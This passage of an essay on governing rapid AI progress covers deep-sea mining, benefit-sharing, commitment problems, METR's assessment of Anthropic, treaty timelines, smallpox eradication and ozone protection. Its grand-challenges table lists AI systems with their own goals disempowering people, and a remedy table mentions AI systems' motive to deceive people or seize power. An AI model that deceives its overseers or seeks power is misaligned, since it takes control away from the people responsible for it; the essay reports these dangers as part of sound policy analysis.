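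The United States is now creating its own route to the same minerals. In April 2025 President Trump ordered faster permits under a 1980 American law meant as a stopgap while countries negotiated the Convention. A January 2026 rule let companies apply for exploration and mining together. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) reports that a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied the next day to mine about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific. Two of the firm's other subsidiaries hold exploration contracts from the Authority for parts of that area.

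In July 2025, members of the Authority condemned the firm's bid to mine under American law, as Inside Climate News' *Nations Denounce Deep Sea Mining Company's Bid to Exploit Metals* reported. The Authority opened an inquiry, and the two subsidiaries challenged it before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The tribunal ruled on 18 July 2026 that the inquiry could continue if it respected the subsidiaries' right to a fair process. That same month, the Authority's council extended one of the exploration contracts by five years. The firm therefore still has a claim under the Authority's system while it tries to mine under American law.

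American regulators expected to decide by mid-December 2026 whether to certify the application. PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) notes that an environmental review and more public comments would still have to follow. Van Dyke, in *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months*, a report sympathetic to the industry, says a US official promised a first mining permit within 12 months. (The seabed exploration leases that the United States awarded in November are a separate matter, because, as Tomassoni (2026) explains in *Trump Administration Awards First-Ever Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Leases*, they cover American federal waters.)

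In Fearon's model, the state that loses less from having no agreement can hold out longer and usually gets better terms. A national permit system gives the United States this advantage, since American companies may be able to mine without the Authority's consent. The permit system also reduces the value of any benefit-sharing rule that the Authority eventually adopts. The advantage is limited because the legality of such mining under international law is disputed, and companies relying on American permits could face lawsuits.

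### Would abundance make grabbing pointless?

The gains in both disputes are modest compared with those in some forecasts about AI. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in a 2018 talk that much larger gains could make cooperation easier. If AI multiplied the world's resources a thousandfold, even a small share would make each party far richer than it is today. A party that tried to take nearly everything would risk losing that wealth in a conflict. Drexler concluded that it would do better to seek a division the others considered reasonably fair. The later essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* restates the argument. Its title refers to outcomes in which almost everyone is better off and almost nobody is worse off.

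The strength of the argument depends on how much people value extra wealth and what happens to a party that tries to grab it and fails. Suppose two parties hold 0.5 each and the total is about to grow to T. They can split it equally, or one of them can try to take 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, the growth never happens and that party still has 0.5. With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of wealth is worth the same, grabbing is worthwhile if its chance of success is above

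ln(T) / ln(1.8 × T)

The next table shows this threshold for two sizes of total and the results for two other views of wealth, with γ as in Jones's model of AI risk.

| How the party values wealth | Total grows to 1.5 | Total grows to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount (γ = 0) | 29% | 56% |
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 41% | 92% |
| Losing value faster than that (γ = 2) | 53% | Over 99.9% |

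With logarithmic utility, a party would have to be nearly certain of success to risk a 50 per cent share of a thousandfold increase by trying to seize 90 per cent. Moving from 50 to 90 per cent adds about 0.59 to its utility at both the smaller total and the thousandfold one, but the loss if the attempt fails rises from 0.41 to 6.9.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* acknowledges in a footnote that logarithmic utility keeps this difference constant, but argues that most people would be much keener to double their present income than to double an enormous windfall. If so, the bottom row of the table describes them better. The top row may better describe a government that wants resources for military strength. If it does, the threshold never rises above 56 per cent, however large the total becomes.

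The assumption about failure matters even more. If a party whose grab fails ends up with 10 per cent of the new total instead of its original 0.5, the threshold with logarithmic utility is 73 per cent whether the total grows to 1.5 or to 1,000. So abundance discourages grabbing only if a failed grab also puts the abundance at risk. A war might do that, but a country that loses a race to build AI could still share in the growth that follows.

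The essay's argument also requires decision-makers to face a single choice about an enormous increase that they can see coming. But a thousandfold increase could arrive as about 17 successive increases of 50 per cent, and a government that looked only one step ahead would face the 41 per cent threshold each time. Drexler acknowledged in 2018 that serious policy discussion did not yet include such abundance, and hoped that researchers would prepare plans for governments to use once it did.

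Some things also remain scarce no matter how much an economy produces, such as high status and power over other people. A government that cared only about its share of the total would lose nothing from a failed grab that left both parties with 0.5, so any chance of success would tempt it. Drexler answers that growth could preserve existing ranks, with billionaires building starships while the poorest people have only orbital spacecraft. This might satisfy those who want to keep their position, but it offers little to a government that wants to overtake its rival. The essay itself calls the desire for power over others "problematic".

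Security is the hardest problem for an agreement to divide future gains. In the example with a total of 1,000, a party that received 10 per cent would be 200 times richer than before, but its rival would have nine times its resources. The weaker party might reasonably prefer to be poorer and safe. The essay asserts that defensive technology could protect the weaker side despite such inequality, but says the question needs more investigation. If defensive technology can't do this, a fair division of wealth matters to each party's survival as well as its comfort, and the winner's advantage in the race models stays high even in a very rich world.

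### Why would a winner share later?

Drexler's argument also assumes that the parties will keep to a division once they agree on it. A frontrunner in AI might sincerely offer its rival half of the future gains in return for restraint today. But if the technology makes the frontrunner much stronger, it will later be able to keep everything, and the rival already knows this. This is a commitment problem, in which a promise that both sides would welcome fails because one of them will later have the power and motive to break it.

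Fearon described this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) as one reason states fight even though a settlement would leave both better off. Robert Powell developed the idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), which shows how a large and rapid shift in power can cause a war even between states that have complete information about each other.

Suppose a frontrunner and a laggard have gains worth 10 to divide in this decade, and AI will bring another 100 in the next. A fight destroys a fifth of everything at stake, and the winner keeps the rest. Each side has an even chance of winning today, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × 0.8 × 110, or 44, to the laggard. By the next decade the frontrunner would win 95 per cent of the time, so the laggard could insist on no more than 0.05 × 0.8 × 100, or 4.

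Even if the frontrunner handed over all of today's gains, the laggard would get only 10 now and 4 later. The laggard therefore does better by fighting, even though fighting leaves a total of 88 and peace would leave 110. A guaranteed payment of 50 in the next decade would make both sides better off than fighting, but the frontrunner would have no reason to pay once it had grown so strong.

Making the future richer does not solve this. If AI brought 1,000 instead of 100, fighting now would be worth 404 to the laggard, and waiting would be worth at most 50. The extra wealth arrives after power has shifted, so the frontrunner can't pay the laggard with it in advance. The example assumes that the laggard values gains in proportion to their size. A more cautious laggard would be less willing to risk losing everything in a fight, but it would still have no reason to trust the frontrunner's promise.

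A government can answer a broken trade agreement with tariffs of its own, but Fearon (1998) points out that the threat of retaliation can fail when today's deal changes tomorrow's balance of power, because the victim may be too weak to retaliate by the time it needs to. He adds that this problem blocks cooperation only if the states can't divide the gains in a way that preserves their present bargaining power. This suggests that a workable sharing arrangement would have to preserve it.

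### Making a promise to share harder to break

Proposals for sharing the benefits of AI differ in what they transfer. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report by Claire Dennis, Sam Manning and colleagues, discusses sharing resources such as computing power, access to AI systems, and money made from AI. The giver can take back some of these much more easily than others.

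Under a windfall clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, a company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever reach an extreme level relative to world economic output. The promise costs the company little when it signs, because such profits still seem unlikely. Courts can enforce the promise as a contract as long as the company remains subject to them. But the clause doesn't bind the company's government, which could change the law, tax the profits first or take over the company, and foreign beneficiaries would have little recourse.

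Countries can easily promise to share distant wealth, but they may reopen the agreement when they better understand what they would have to give up. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea gave developing countries rights to mining technology long before anyone could mine the seabed at a profit. Industrialised countries withheld their participation until those rights were removed.

Shared equity would give other governments, or an international fund, part-ownership of the leading AI companies from the start. Shares have an advantage over a promise of future donations because their value rises as soon as investors expect large profits, so holders could sell some before the decisive shift in power. But shares are still claims under the law of the company's home country, and a government willing to break a treaty could also freeze or cancel foreigners' shares.

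Computing power is harder to take back if the chips are on the recipient's territory. It also gives the recipient some ability to develop AI itself, which helps preserve the balance between the two sides. But that ability is also dangerous, because a race is usually riskier when the developers are more capable, and the recipient could use the chips for work the agreement forbids, just as a country could misuse help with peaceful nuclear energy. The chips also become outdated, so the recipient would still depend on its supplier.

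Providing AI services over the internet carries less of this risk because the provider keeps the system and can monitor how customers use it. The Africa Group's federated model for pathogens is similar in that users get results while the provider keeps the data. This protects a provider that fears exploitation, but a country that depends on a rival's AI is vulnerable because the rival can switch it off.

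The transfers a recipient can trust most are those the giver can't reverse, but these are also the hardest to control if the recipient breaks the agreement. Medicines and money are safer to hand over than chips, though they do less to stop the recipient falling behind in power.

One partial solution is to transfer the benefits in stages. Suppose a year of restraint by the laggard is worth 8 to the frontrunner, which pays 5 for it. The frontrunner gains 3 by paying, and the laggard can abandon its restraint if a payment doesn't arrive, so neither has to trust the other for more than a year. The fund for phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals also paid countries as they complied. Staged payments could keep the two sides' strength roughly level as well, the condition Fearon identified.

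The arrangement lasts only while the frontrunner needs the laggard's restraint. If better AI let the frontrunner protect itself by other means, and a year of restraint became worth only 4 to it, it would stop paying. Recipients could delay that by keeping other leverage. For example, they could let AI companies sell in their markets only if the companies shared benefits, much as Knowledge Ecology International suggests for vaccines. This would work as long as the companies wanted foreign customers. Staged payments suit gradual change, but if AI transformed the balance of power within a few months, the frontrunner might have a reason to make only the first payment.

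## Why several urgent decisions at once strain governments and treaties

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Governments would then have to deal with several dangers and several large opportunities at once.

### A century of progress in a decade

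Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the research AI could do is growing about 25-fold a year, because each year the cost of running a model of a given ability falls tenfold and the computing power available to run models grows 2.5-fold. Once AI contributes as much as human researchers do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate.

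Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easiest discoveries come first and researchers working at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that making a century of progress in a decade would require a 600-fold increase in research effort, which means effort would have to almost double every year. In their conservative scenario, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten million-fold in a decade. That leaves plenty of room for error, but the scenario starts only once AI matches human researchers, which they think is likely within two decades.

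If the events of 1925 to 2025 had happened ten times as fast, but people had still thought and negotiated at their usual speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in it, later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would probably have been much riskier.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the term "grand challenges" for developments whose handling could greatly affect the long-term future.

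| Grand challenge | An example |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | AI systems with their own goals disempower people |
| Highly destructive technologies | Engineered pathogens, drone swarms, far larger nuclear arsenals |
| Concentration of power | A leader with a loyal automated army no longer needs human supporters |
| Value lock-in | A regime uses AI to make its ideology permanent |
| AI agents and digital minds | Societies must decide whether AI systems have rights |
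| Space governance | One country claims most of the resources beyond Earth |
| New competitive pressures | The countries that take most shortcuts on safety grow fastest |
| Disruption of public reasoning | AI persuades people of falsehoods, or people ignore good advice from AI |
| Abundance | A few people capture most of the new wealth |
| Unknown unknowns | Developments that nobody has foreseen |

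One response is to work only on making superintelligence safe, then ask it to solve the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some of them, such as nanotechnology, which they expect to come late. But other dangers could arrive before superintelligence. For example, somebody might use less advanced AI to seize a country, and would then control whatever came later.

Some opportunities also disappear early. Before anyone knows who will win, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of an immense future to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that even an early deal would face the commitment problem. Early rules can last a long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and the last significant agreement has survived almost unchanged for nearly 60 years.

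### Experiments, factories and slow users

AI can't speed up every part of research. Cells take time to grow, drug trials take years, and somebody has to build the laboratories. If a fifth of a project's time goes to steps that nobody can speed up, the project can go at most five times as fast, even if everything else becomes instant. For a tenfold speed-up, such steps can take up no more than a tenth of the original time.

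MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI could design much better experiments, use simulations and reanalyse old data. To allow for physical limits, they raise the required increase in research effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold, which is still far below their conservative projection. They also point out that rapid progress in mathematics and computer science could amount to a century's worth of progress overall, even if medicine stood still.

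That last reply supports their forecast more than it supports their argument about governance. Drone swarms, nuclear arsenals and space mining all require physical production, so if progress were concentrated in software, these challenges would probably arrive later and further apart, and governments would have more time for each.

Another objection is that people adopt technologies slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the effects of AI depend on how fast organisations change, which can take decades. Factories needed about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners had to redesign buildings and ways of working. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but it is less reassuring about danger, because a single developer could lose control of a system that hardly anyone had adopted. Slow adoption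 could also hurt governments in particular. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote, British and American officials doing sensitive work could not easily use the best publicly available AI models.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

The best recent evidence on the pace of AI progress comes from Anthropic, which uses its own AI to build better AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent about eleven weeks in 2026 studying the company's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration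 to the use of AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

A doubling at one company is far less than a tenfold speed-up across all technology. The measure also covers well-specified tasks, which are easier to grade than most real work. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

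Even so, a doubling implies a large change in how researchers work, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Better models come from better software and more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model their own work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings Cotra's rough estimate to ten times.

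In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated their own speed-up at about 12-fold, but Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence. Cotra's "naive extrapolation" puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, but it extends a short trend far into the future. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times.

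### How long treaties take

Treaties have usually taken much longer than a year.

| Agreement | Detailed talks began | Text adopted or opened for signature | Took effect | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | December 1986 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 2 years |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | About 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
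| Convention on the Law of the Sea | December 1973 | December 1982 | November 1994 | 21 years |

The choice of starting date affects these figures, since governments often discuss a problem for years before anyone drafts a text. If technology advanced ten times faster than in the past, about 20 years of change would happen in the two years that the Montreal Protocol took. An agreement that defined the dangerous technology precisely at the start could be out of date before it took effect.

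Governments can move much faster. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, they agreed by September on a convention requiring countries to report such accidents quickly, and it took effect in October. But the disaster had already happened, and the convention required little else. With AI, the United Nations' scientific panel has warned that clear evidence may come too late.

States need not wait for ratification to start applying an agreement. The main post-war trade agreement, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, was applied provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995. States could similarly start observing limits on AI while their parliaments considered them. But they can't easily shorten the time it takes to settle a real conflict of interest, as the unfinished annex on pathogens shows.

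### Five agreements that all have to work

Suppose the world needs five agreements, and each has an 80 per cent chance of success. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five succeed is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

Agreements affect one another. When the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in June 2002, Russia announced the next day that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. A successful agreement can also help a later one. The inspections that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted for shorter-range missiles in 1987 became a model for their 1991 treaty on long-range weapons.

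To illustrate such effects, suppose governments attempt the five agreements in order. The first has an 80 per cent chance of success. Each later one has a 90 per cent chance if the one before it succeeded and a 40 per cent chance if it failed. Considered alone, each agreement still has an 80 per cent chance.

| | All five succeed | Two or fewer succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | 33% | 6% |
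| Each result affects the next | 52% | 15% |

Complete success and widespread failure both become more likely. The order of the agreements also begins to matter, because the probability that all five succeed rises from 52 to 62 per cent if governments start with an easier one that has a 95 per cent chance of success.

Time matters even more. If the chances are independent and negotiators can retry each failed agreement once with the same odds, all five succeed 82 per cent of the time. Rapid technological change can leave no time for a second attempt. The example is pessimistic in one way, because some agreements can partly substitute for others. For instance, a working limit on the largest AI training runs would make a separate treaty on some AI-enabled weapons less urgent.

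### How racing weakens the checks that could slow it

Developers racing each other have less time to examine each new AI system. When a developer rushes these examinations, its rivals have less reason to believe it is being careful. A rival that expects carelessness has more reason to hurry, which leaves even less time to examine the next system.

Parts of this loop are visible at Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that the company completed training runs for one unreleased model in August or September and another in September or October, so its models were changing while METR was assessing the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning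 threshold. Outsiders therefore learned of a possible warning sign nearly four months late.

Competition also limited what METR could publish. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that revealing what drove the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". That danger is real, but the secrecy also means that rivals and governments have to rely on METR's account of how fast Anthropic is moving.

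Developers can try to break the loop. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman also backed placing independent evaluators inside the leading companies. Evaluators already there when a model finishes training lose less time, but their findings will reassure a rival only if the rival trusts them.

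### Remedies that make another danger worse

Aspirin can relieve a headache but cause stomach bleeding. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener's *Risk versus Risk* (1995) examines many cases in medicine and environmental policy where acting against one risk increases another. Proposals for governing AI have the same problem. The table draws mainly on trade-offs that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss.

| Remedy | Danger it reduces | Danger it may increase |
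|---|---|---|
| Put the most advanced AI in one project | Racing | Concentrated power |
| Give many parties access to advanced AI | Concentrated power | Racing and misuse |
| Expand surveillance with AI | Bioterrorism and coups | Permanent authoritarian rule |
| Give AI systems rights | AI systems' motive to deceive people or seize power | Gradual loss of human control |
| Adopt strict safety rules in one country | Accidents in that country | Careless countries pulling ahead |

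Centralisation is the clearest case. Suppose that merging rival AI projects cuts the risk of losing control of AI from 10 to 4 per cent. If a permanent dictatorship would be equally bad, the merger is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of dictatorship by less than 6 percentage points. Nobody can estimate either change in risk well, and people also disagree about which outcome would be worse.

The advice in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains a similar tension. To prevent concentrated power, MacAskill and Moorhouse want many parties to have access to frontier AI and democratic countries to share the data centres and chip production behind it. But like Aschenbrenner, they also see a comfortable lead as a chance to slow down at the most dangerous time, and spreading the technology makes that lead harder to keep. Sharing AI services rather than chips would reconcile the two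 aims, but would leave everyone else dependent on the leader.

Graham and Wiener recommend looking for measures that reduce both risks at once. Better ventilation and stockpiles of protective equipment would reduce the danger from engineered pathogens without giving anyone much new power. Such measures are easier to miss when separate ministries or treaty bodies handle each danger. A body set up only to prevent AI accidents might recommend a single worldwide AI project without having to answer for how that project would concentrate power.

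### Do crises crowd each other out?

Even if officials knew the right measures, a public preoccupied with one crisis might stop supporting action on the others. According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people can worry only so much, so a new threat makes them less concerned about older ones. Researchers had an unusual chance to test this hypothesis during the COVID-19 pandemic.

In *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Three of four measures of how serious respondents considered climate change did not change significantly. The fourth, the perceived threat to themselves and their families, fell by only 0.1 on a five-point scale. During a strict lockdown, 55 per cent still considered climate change the bigger threat to the world's future, while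 33 per cent chose COVID-19. But the share of UK tweets containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 to 0.064 per cent. The survey can't rule out that climate protests and wildfires raised concern while the pandemic lowered it.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found a similar split in the United States, Italy and China in *Examining evidence for the finite pool of worry*. As attention to COVID-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. But among 7,998 people in a Norwegian panel, worry about climate change fell slightly between January 2020 and January 2021, although the fall was unrelated to how much they worried about catching the virus. Overall, the pandemic seems to have reduced people's attention to climate change more than their concern about it.

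Negotiating treaties takes the time of specialists and ministers, who are limited in number and whose time is harder to replace than public sympathy. In 2020 the pandemic stopped delegates from travelling, so governments postponed that year's UN climate summit until 2021. They also postponed a conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which met in August 2022. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and it blocked the final document over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear power station that its forces had occupied. Because travel was the obstacle, these delays are weak evidence that governments lacked attention, but they do show how one crisis can push a negotiation into the middle of another.

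In *Global polycrisis* (2024), Michael Lawrence, Thomas Homer-Dixon and colleagues describe three ways crises become entangled. Several systems can share an underlying stress, a crisis in one system can set off a crisis in another, or crises in different systems can keep making each other worse. The review conference fits the second pattern, and the loop between racing and weak checking resembles the third. The framework helps officials look for connections but doesn't measure their strength.

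### When more issues make agreement easier

More problems also give negotiators more to bargain with. Suppose an agreement on AI would leave one country 6 points better off and another 2 points worse off, while an agreement on trade would do the reverse. Either agreement would fail on its own because one country would lose from it, but together they would leave each country 4 points better off. Political scientists call combining agreements in this way issue linkage.

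Paul Poast's *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012) tests whether linking issues helps governments reach agreement. Most studies of treaties leave out negotiations that failed, but Poast collected data on both failed and successful talks about European military alliances between 1860 and 1945. He found that offers to include trade terms substantially raised the chance of agreement. Christina Davis (2004) found a similar effect in American negotiations with Japan and the European Union over farm trade from 1970 to 1999. Governments opened their agricultural markets further when the talks also covered industry, because exporters who wanted an industrial deal then lobbied against the farmers who opposed it.

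Neither study involved a technology that could cause a global catastrophe, and the mechanism Davis found requires domestic groups that expect to gain. AI could create many such groups. For example, companies that want foreign chips, customers or data might press their governments to accept safety limits as part of a wider bargain.

Linking issues also allows the hardest one to hold up the rest. The Doha Round of trade talks, which began in 2001, treated nearly everything as one package, and disputes over agriculture helped stall the whole package. In the Law of the Sea treaty, naval powers kept their freedom of passage through straits, and coastal states gained economic rights up to 200 nautical miles from shore. That exchange helped produce a text covering most uses of the ocean, but a dispute over seabed minerals kept most industrialised countries out for twelve years. Negotiators who combine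 AI safety with trade or benefit-sharing could reduce the risk of such delays by letting urgent safety limits take effect first, although they would lose some of the package's leverage.

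## How smallpox was eradicated and the ozone layer protected

The United States and the Soviet Union helped eradicate smallpox at the height of the Cold War, and every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty that protects the ozone layer. Both efforts needed almost universal cooperation, and governments had limited ways to force anyone to take part.

### The decision to eradicate smallpox

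Smallpox killed up to 300 million people in the twentieth century, according to Origins, a history magazine. Barrett (2004), in *Eradication versus control*, distinguishes eliminating a disease, which a country can do within its own borders, from eradicating it, which requires elimination everywhere. Most rich countries had eliminated smallpox by the 1950s, but they still had to vaccinate their people because travellers could bring it back.

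In 1953 WHO's member states rejected a proposal to eradicate smallpox. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the idea in 1958 and promised 25 million doses of vaccine, according to a Center for Global Development case study. Smallpox was then constantly present in 59 countries and territories, home to 59 per cent of the world's population, according to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Intensifies Its Campaign to Eradicate Smallpox*. The Soviet Union had eliminated the disease in the 1930s but kept importing cases from its Asian neighbours, so it stood to benefit from eradication abroad.

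WHO began a programme in 1959 that aimed to vaccinate at least 80 per cent of people in the affected countries. If a patient would infect R other people in a population without immunity, outbreaks die out once the immune share exceeds 1 − 1/R. This threshold is 80 per cent if R is 5, a value within the usual range of estimates for smallpox. But a country could reach 80 per cent overall and still have crowded districts where few people were immune. The programme also had very little money, and seven years later the disease was still widespread.

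In 1966 WHO's member states approved a ten-year intensified programme, with $2.4 million a year from the organization's own budget. The budget passed by only two votes. WHO's director-general, Marcelino Candau, doubted that eradication was possible. Donald Henderson, the American who ran the programme, later recalled that Candau wanted an American in charge so that the United States would take the blame when it failed.

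### Searching for patients

According to the 1977 review *Smallpox eradication*, an estimated 10 to 15 million people in 44 countries caught smallpox in 1967. The Soviet Union became the largest donor of vaccine and eventually gave about 1.4 billion doses. The United States paid for a campaign in 20 countries of West and Central Africa and sent many specialists. Freeze-dried vaccine could survive tropical heat, and a new two-pronged needle allowed each vial to vaccinate four times as many people.

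The most important change in method came from a vaccine shortage. When an outbreak began in eastern Nigeria in December 1966, William Foege, an American doctor working there, did not have enough vaccine for everyone. His team used missionaries' radios to locate patients, then vaccinated the people around them, and the outbreak stopped. In this method, which became known as surveillance and containment, health workers searched for patients, isolated them, and traced and vaccinated their contacts. Vaccination could prevent the illness even a few days after exposure.

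Suppose a patient would infect five people on average if nobody were immune, but 60 per cent of the population already is. The patient then infects two people on average, so the epidemic grows. To make it shrink, mass vaccination would have to raise the immune share above 80 per cent. Health workers could instead leave the immune share at 60 per cent and prevent more than half of the remaining infections by reaching patients and their contacts quickly.

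Surveillance worked because smallpox was easy to find. Nearly everyone who caught it developed a distinctive rash, and patients seldom infected others before they were visibly ill. In India, searchers visited more than 100 million households in a single round. According to the 1977 review, such surveillance is essential, since a programme aiming for zero cases has to know where the remaining ones are.

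The last person to catch smallpox naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977 and recovered. A laboratory accident in Birmingham, England, killed a medical photographer the following year. International commissions certified a region only after at least two years without a case, and they checked surveillance records to be sure that health workers would have noticed one. WHO declared smallpox eradicated on 8 May 1980.

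### A 400-to-1 return that donors hesitated to pay for

The smallpox eradication programme cost about $300 million, one third of it from international contributions, according to Healio's *Pivotal strategies in smallpox eradication* (2013). The affected countries paid most of the rest. Vaccination, quarantine and treatment had been costing the world about $1 billion a year, so the programme cost about as much as four months of that spending. Barrett (2007), in *The Smallpox Eradication Game*, puts the global ratio of benefits to costs above 400 to 1.

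Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, in which one infected country could force all the others to keep vaccinating. A poor government facing malaria, hunger or civil war might have had more urgent priorities. Suppose eliminating smallpox would cost such a country 10 and benefit it by 6, but save the rest of the world 100. The country wouldn't pay for it alone, but a grant of 5 would leave it 1 better off and the rest of the world 95 better off. Some governments would have paid but had no health service able to run a campaign, so they needed staff and vehicles as well as money.

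Rich countries should have been eager to help. In 1968 alone, the United States spent about $150 million protecting itself from smallpox, which it no longer had. This was more than all international donors gave to the programme in a decade. If eradication ended that spending after ten years, the savings would have been worth about $1.8 billion at a discount rate of 5 per cent. The United States could have paid the entire international share of $100 million and expected to gain, even if it put the chance of success at only 6 per cent.

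Yet money was always short. *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, a chapter of WHO's official history, describes repeated requests for a few million dollars more, none of which got an adequate response. Donated vaccine was continually scarce too. Global Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, which summarises Barrett's explanation, attributes part of the problem to free-riding among donors. Many experts also doubted that eradication would work, because WHO's campaign against malaria was failing. But on the figures above, doubt would justify refusing to contribute only if failure seemed almost certain.

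The same official history concludes that success was "never a certainty", even in the last years. Bangladesh had stopped transmission by 1971, but refugees returning after its war of independence brought the virus back. India recorded about 188,000 cases in 1974, and the health minister of Bihar, the worst-affected state, wanted to abandon containment and return to mass vaccination. Somalia's final epidemic infected more than 3,000 people in 1977. Nomads had been carrying the virus back and forth across a desert, and Somalia and Ethiopia went to war over that desert three months before the epidemic ended. If the campaign had been slightly slower, it might have had to search for the last cases in a war zone.

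### From a chemical hypothesis to a treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular coolants, spray-can propellants and foaming agents because they don't burn or poison people. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that the stability of CFCs made them dangerous. They survive long enough to drift into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone in a cycle:

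Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy about 100,000 ozone molecules. A thinner ozone layer lets through more ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer and cataracts and damages crops.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but scientists then lowered their estimates of the danger. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, and by 1984 it had reduced this to between 2 and 4 per cent. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 reflected this uncertainty. Governments promised to do research and share information. They set no limits on CFCs, but they created a standing forum for negotiating them.

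Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about 40 per cent, which nobody had predicted. Governments agreed on limits in the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had settled the cause of the Antarctic loss. Shortly afterwards, an expedition to Antarctica found strong evidence that chlorine from CFCs was responsible.

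The decision was easy for the United States on economic grounds. In 1988 its Environmental Protection Agency estimated the costs and benefits of limits, counting as benefits mainly the skin cancer deaths they would prevent.

| | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| The United States limits CFCs alone | $1,363 billion | $21 billion |
| Other countries join under the Protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion |

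These figures depend heavily on the value placed on lives saved far in the future, but even if the estimated benefits were fifty times too high, acting alone would still have been worthwhile. The United States was therefore not in a prisoner's dilemma, though countries with poorer populations or less concern about skin cancer might have been.

A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had opposed regulation for years but began to support international limits in 1986. It was well placed to develop substitutes, and a common rule would stop foreign competitors from undercutting it with CFCs.

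### How the rules gave countries reasons to join

Trade restrictions discouraged free-riding. Members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, then stop exporting to them, and later stop buying products such as refrigerators that contained them. Suppose a country gains 10 by staying outside and making CFCs, but loses 0.2 in trade for each country that has joined. It does better by joining only if there are more than 50 members. Enough countries therefore had to join early to make joining attractive to the rest. The Protocol helped by taking effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two thirds of global consumption, had ratified it. The threat of trade restrictions was also credible, because companies that had given up CFCs wanted their governments to keep out cheap imports from competitors that had not.

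Developing countries that used little of the chemicals got a ten-year grace period. Rich countries would pay for the research into substitutes, and poorer ones could switch once prices had fallen. But the delay also allowed factories in developing countries to go on making CFCs legally after rich countries had banned them, and smugglers sold some of the output in the United States and Europe during the 1990s.

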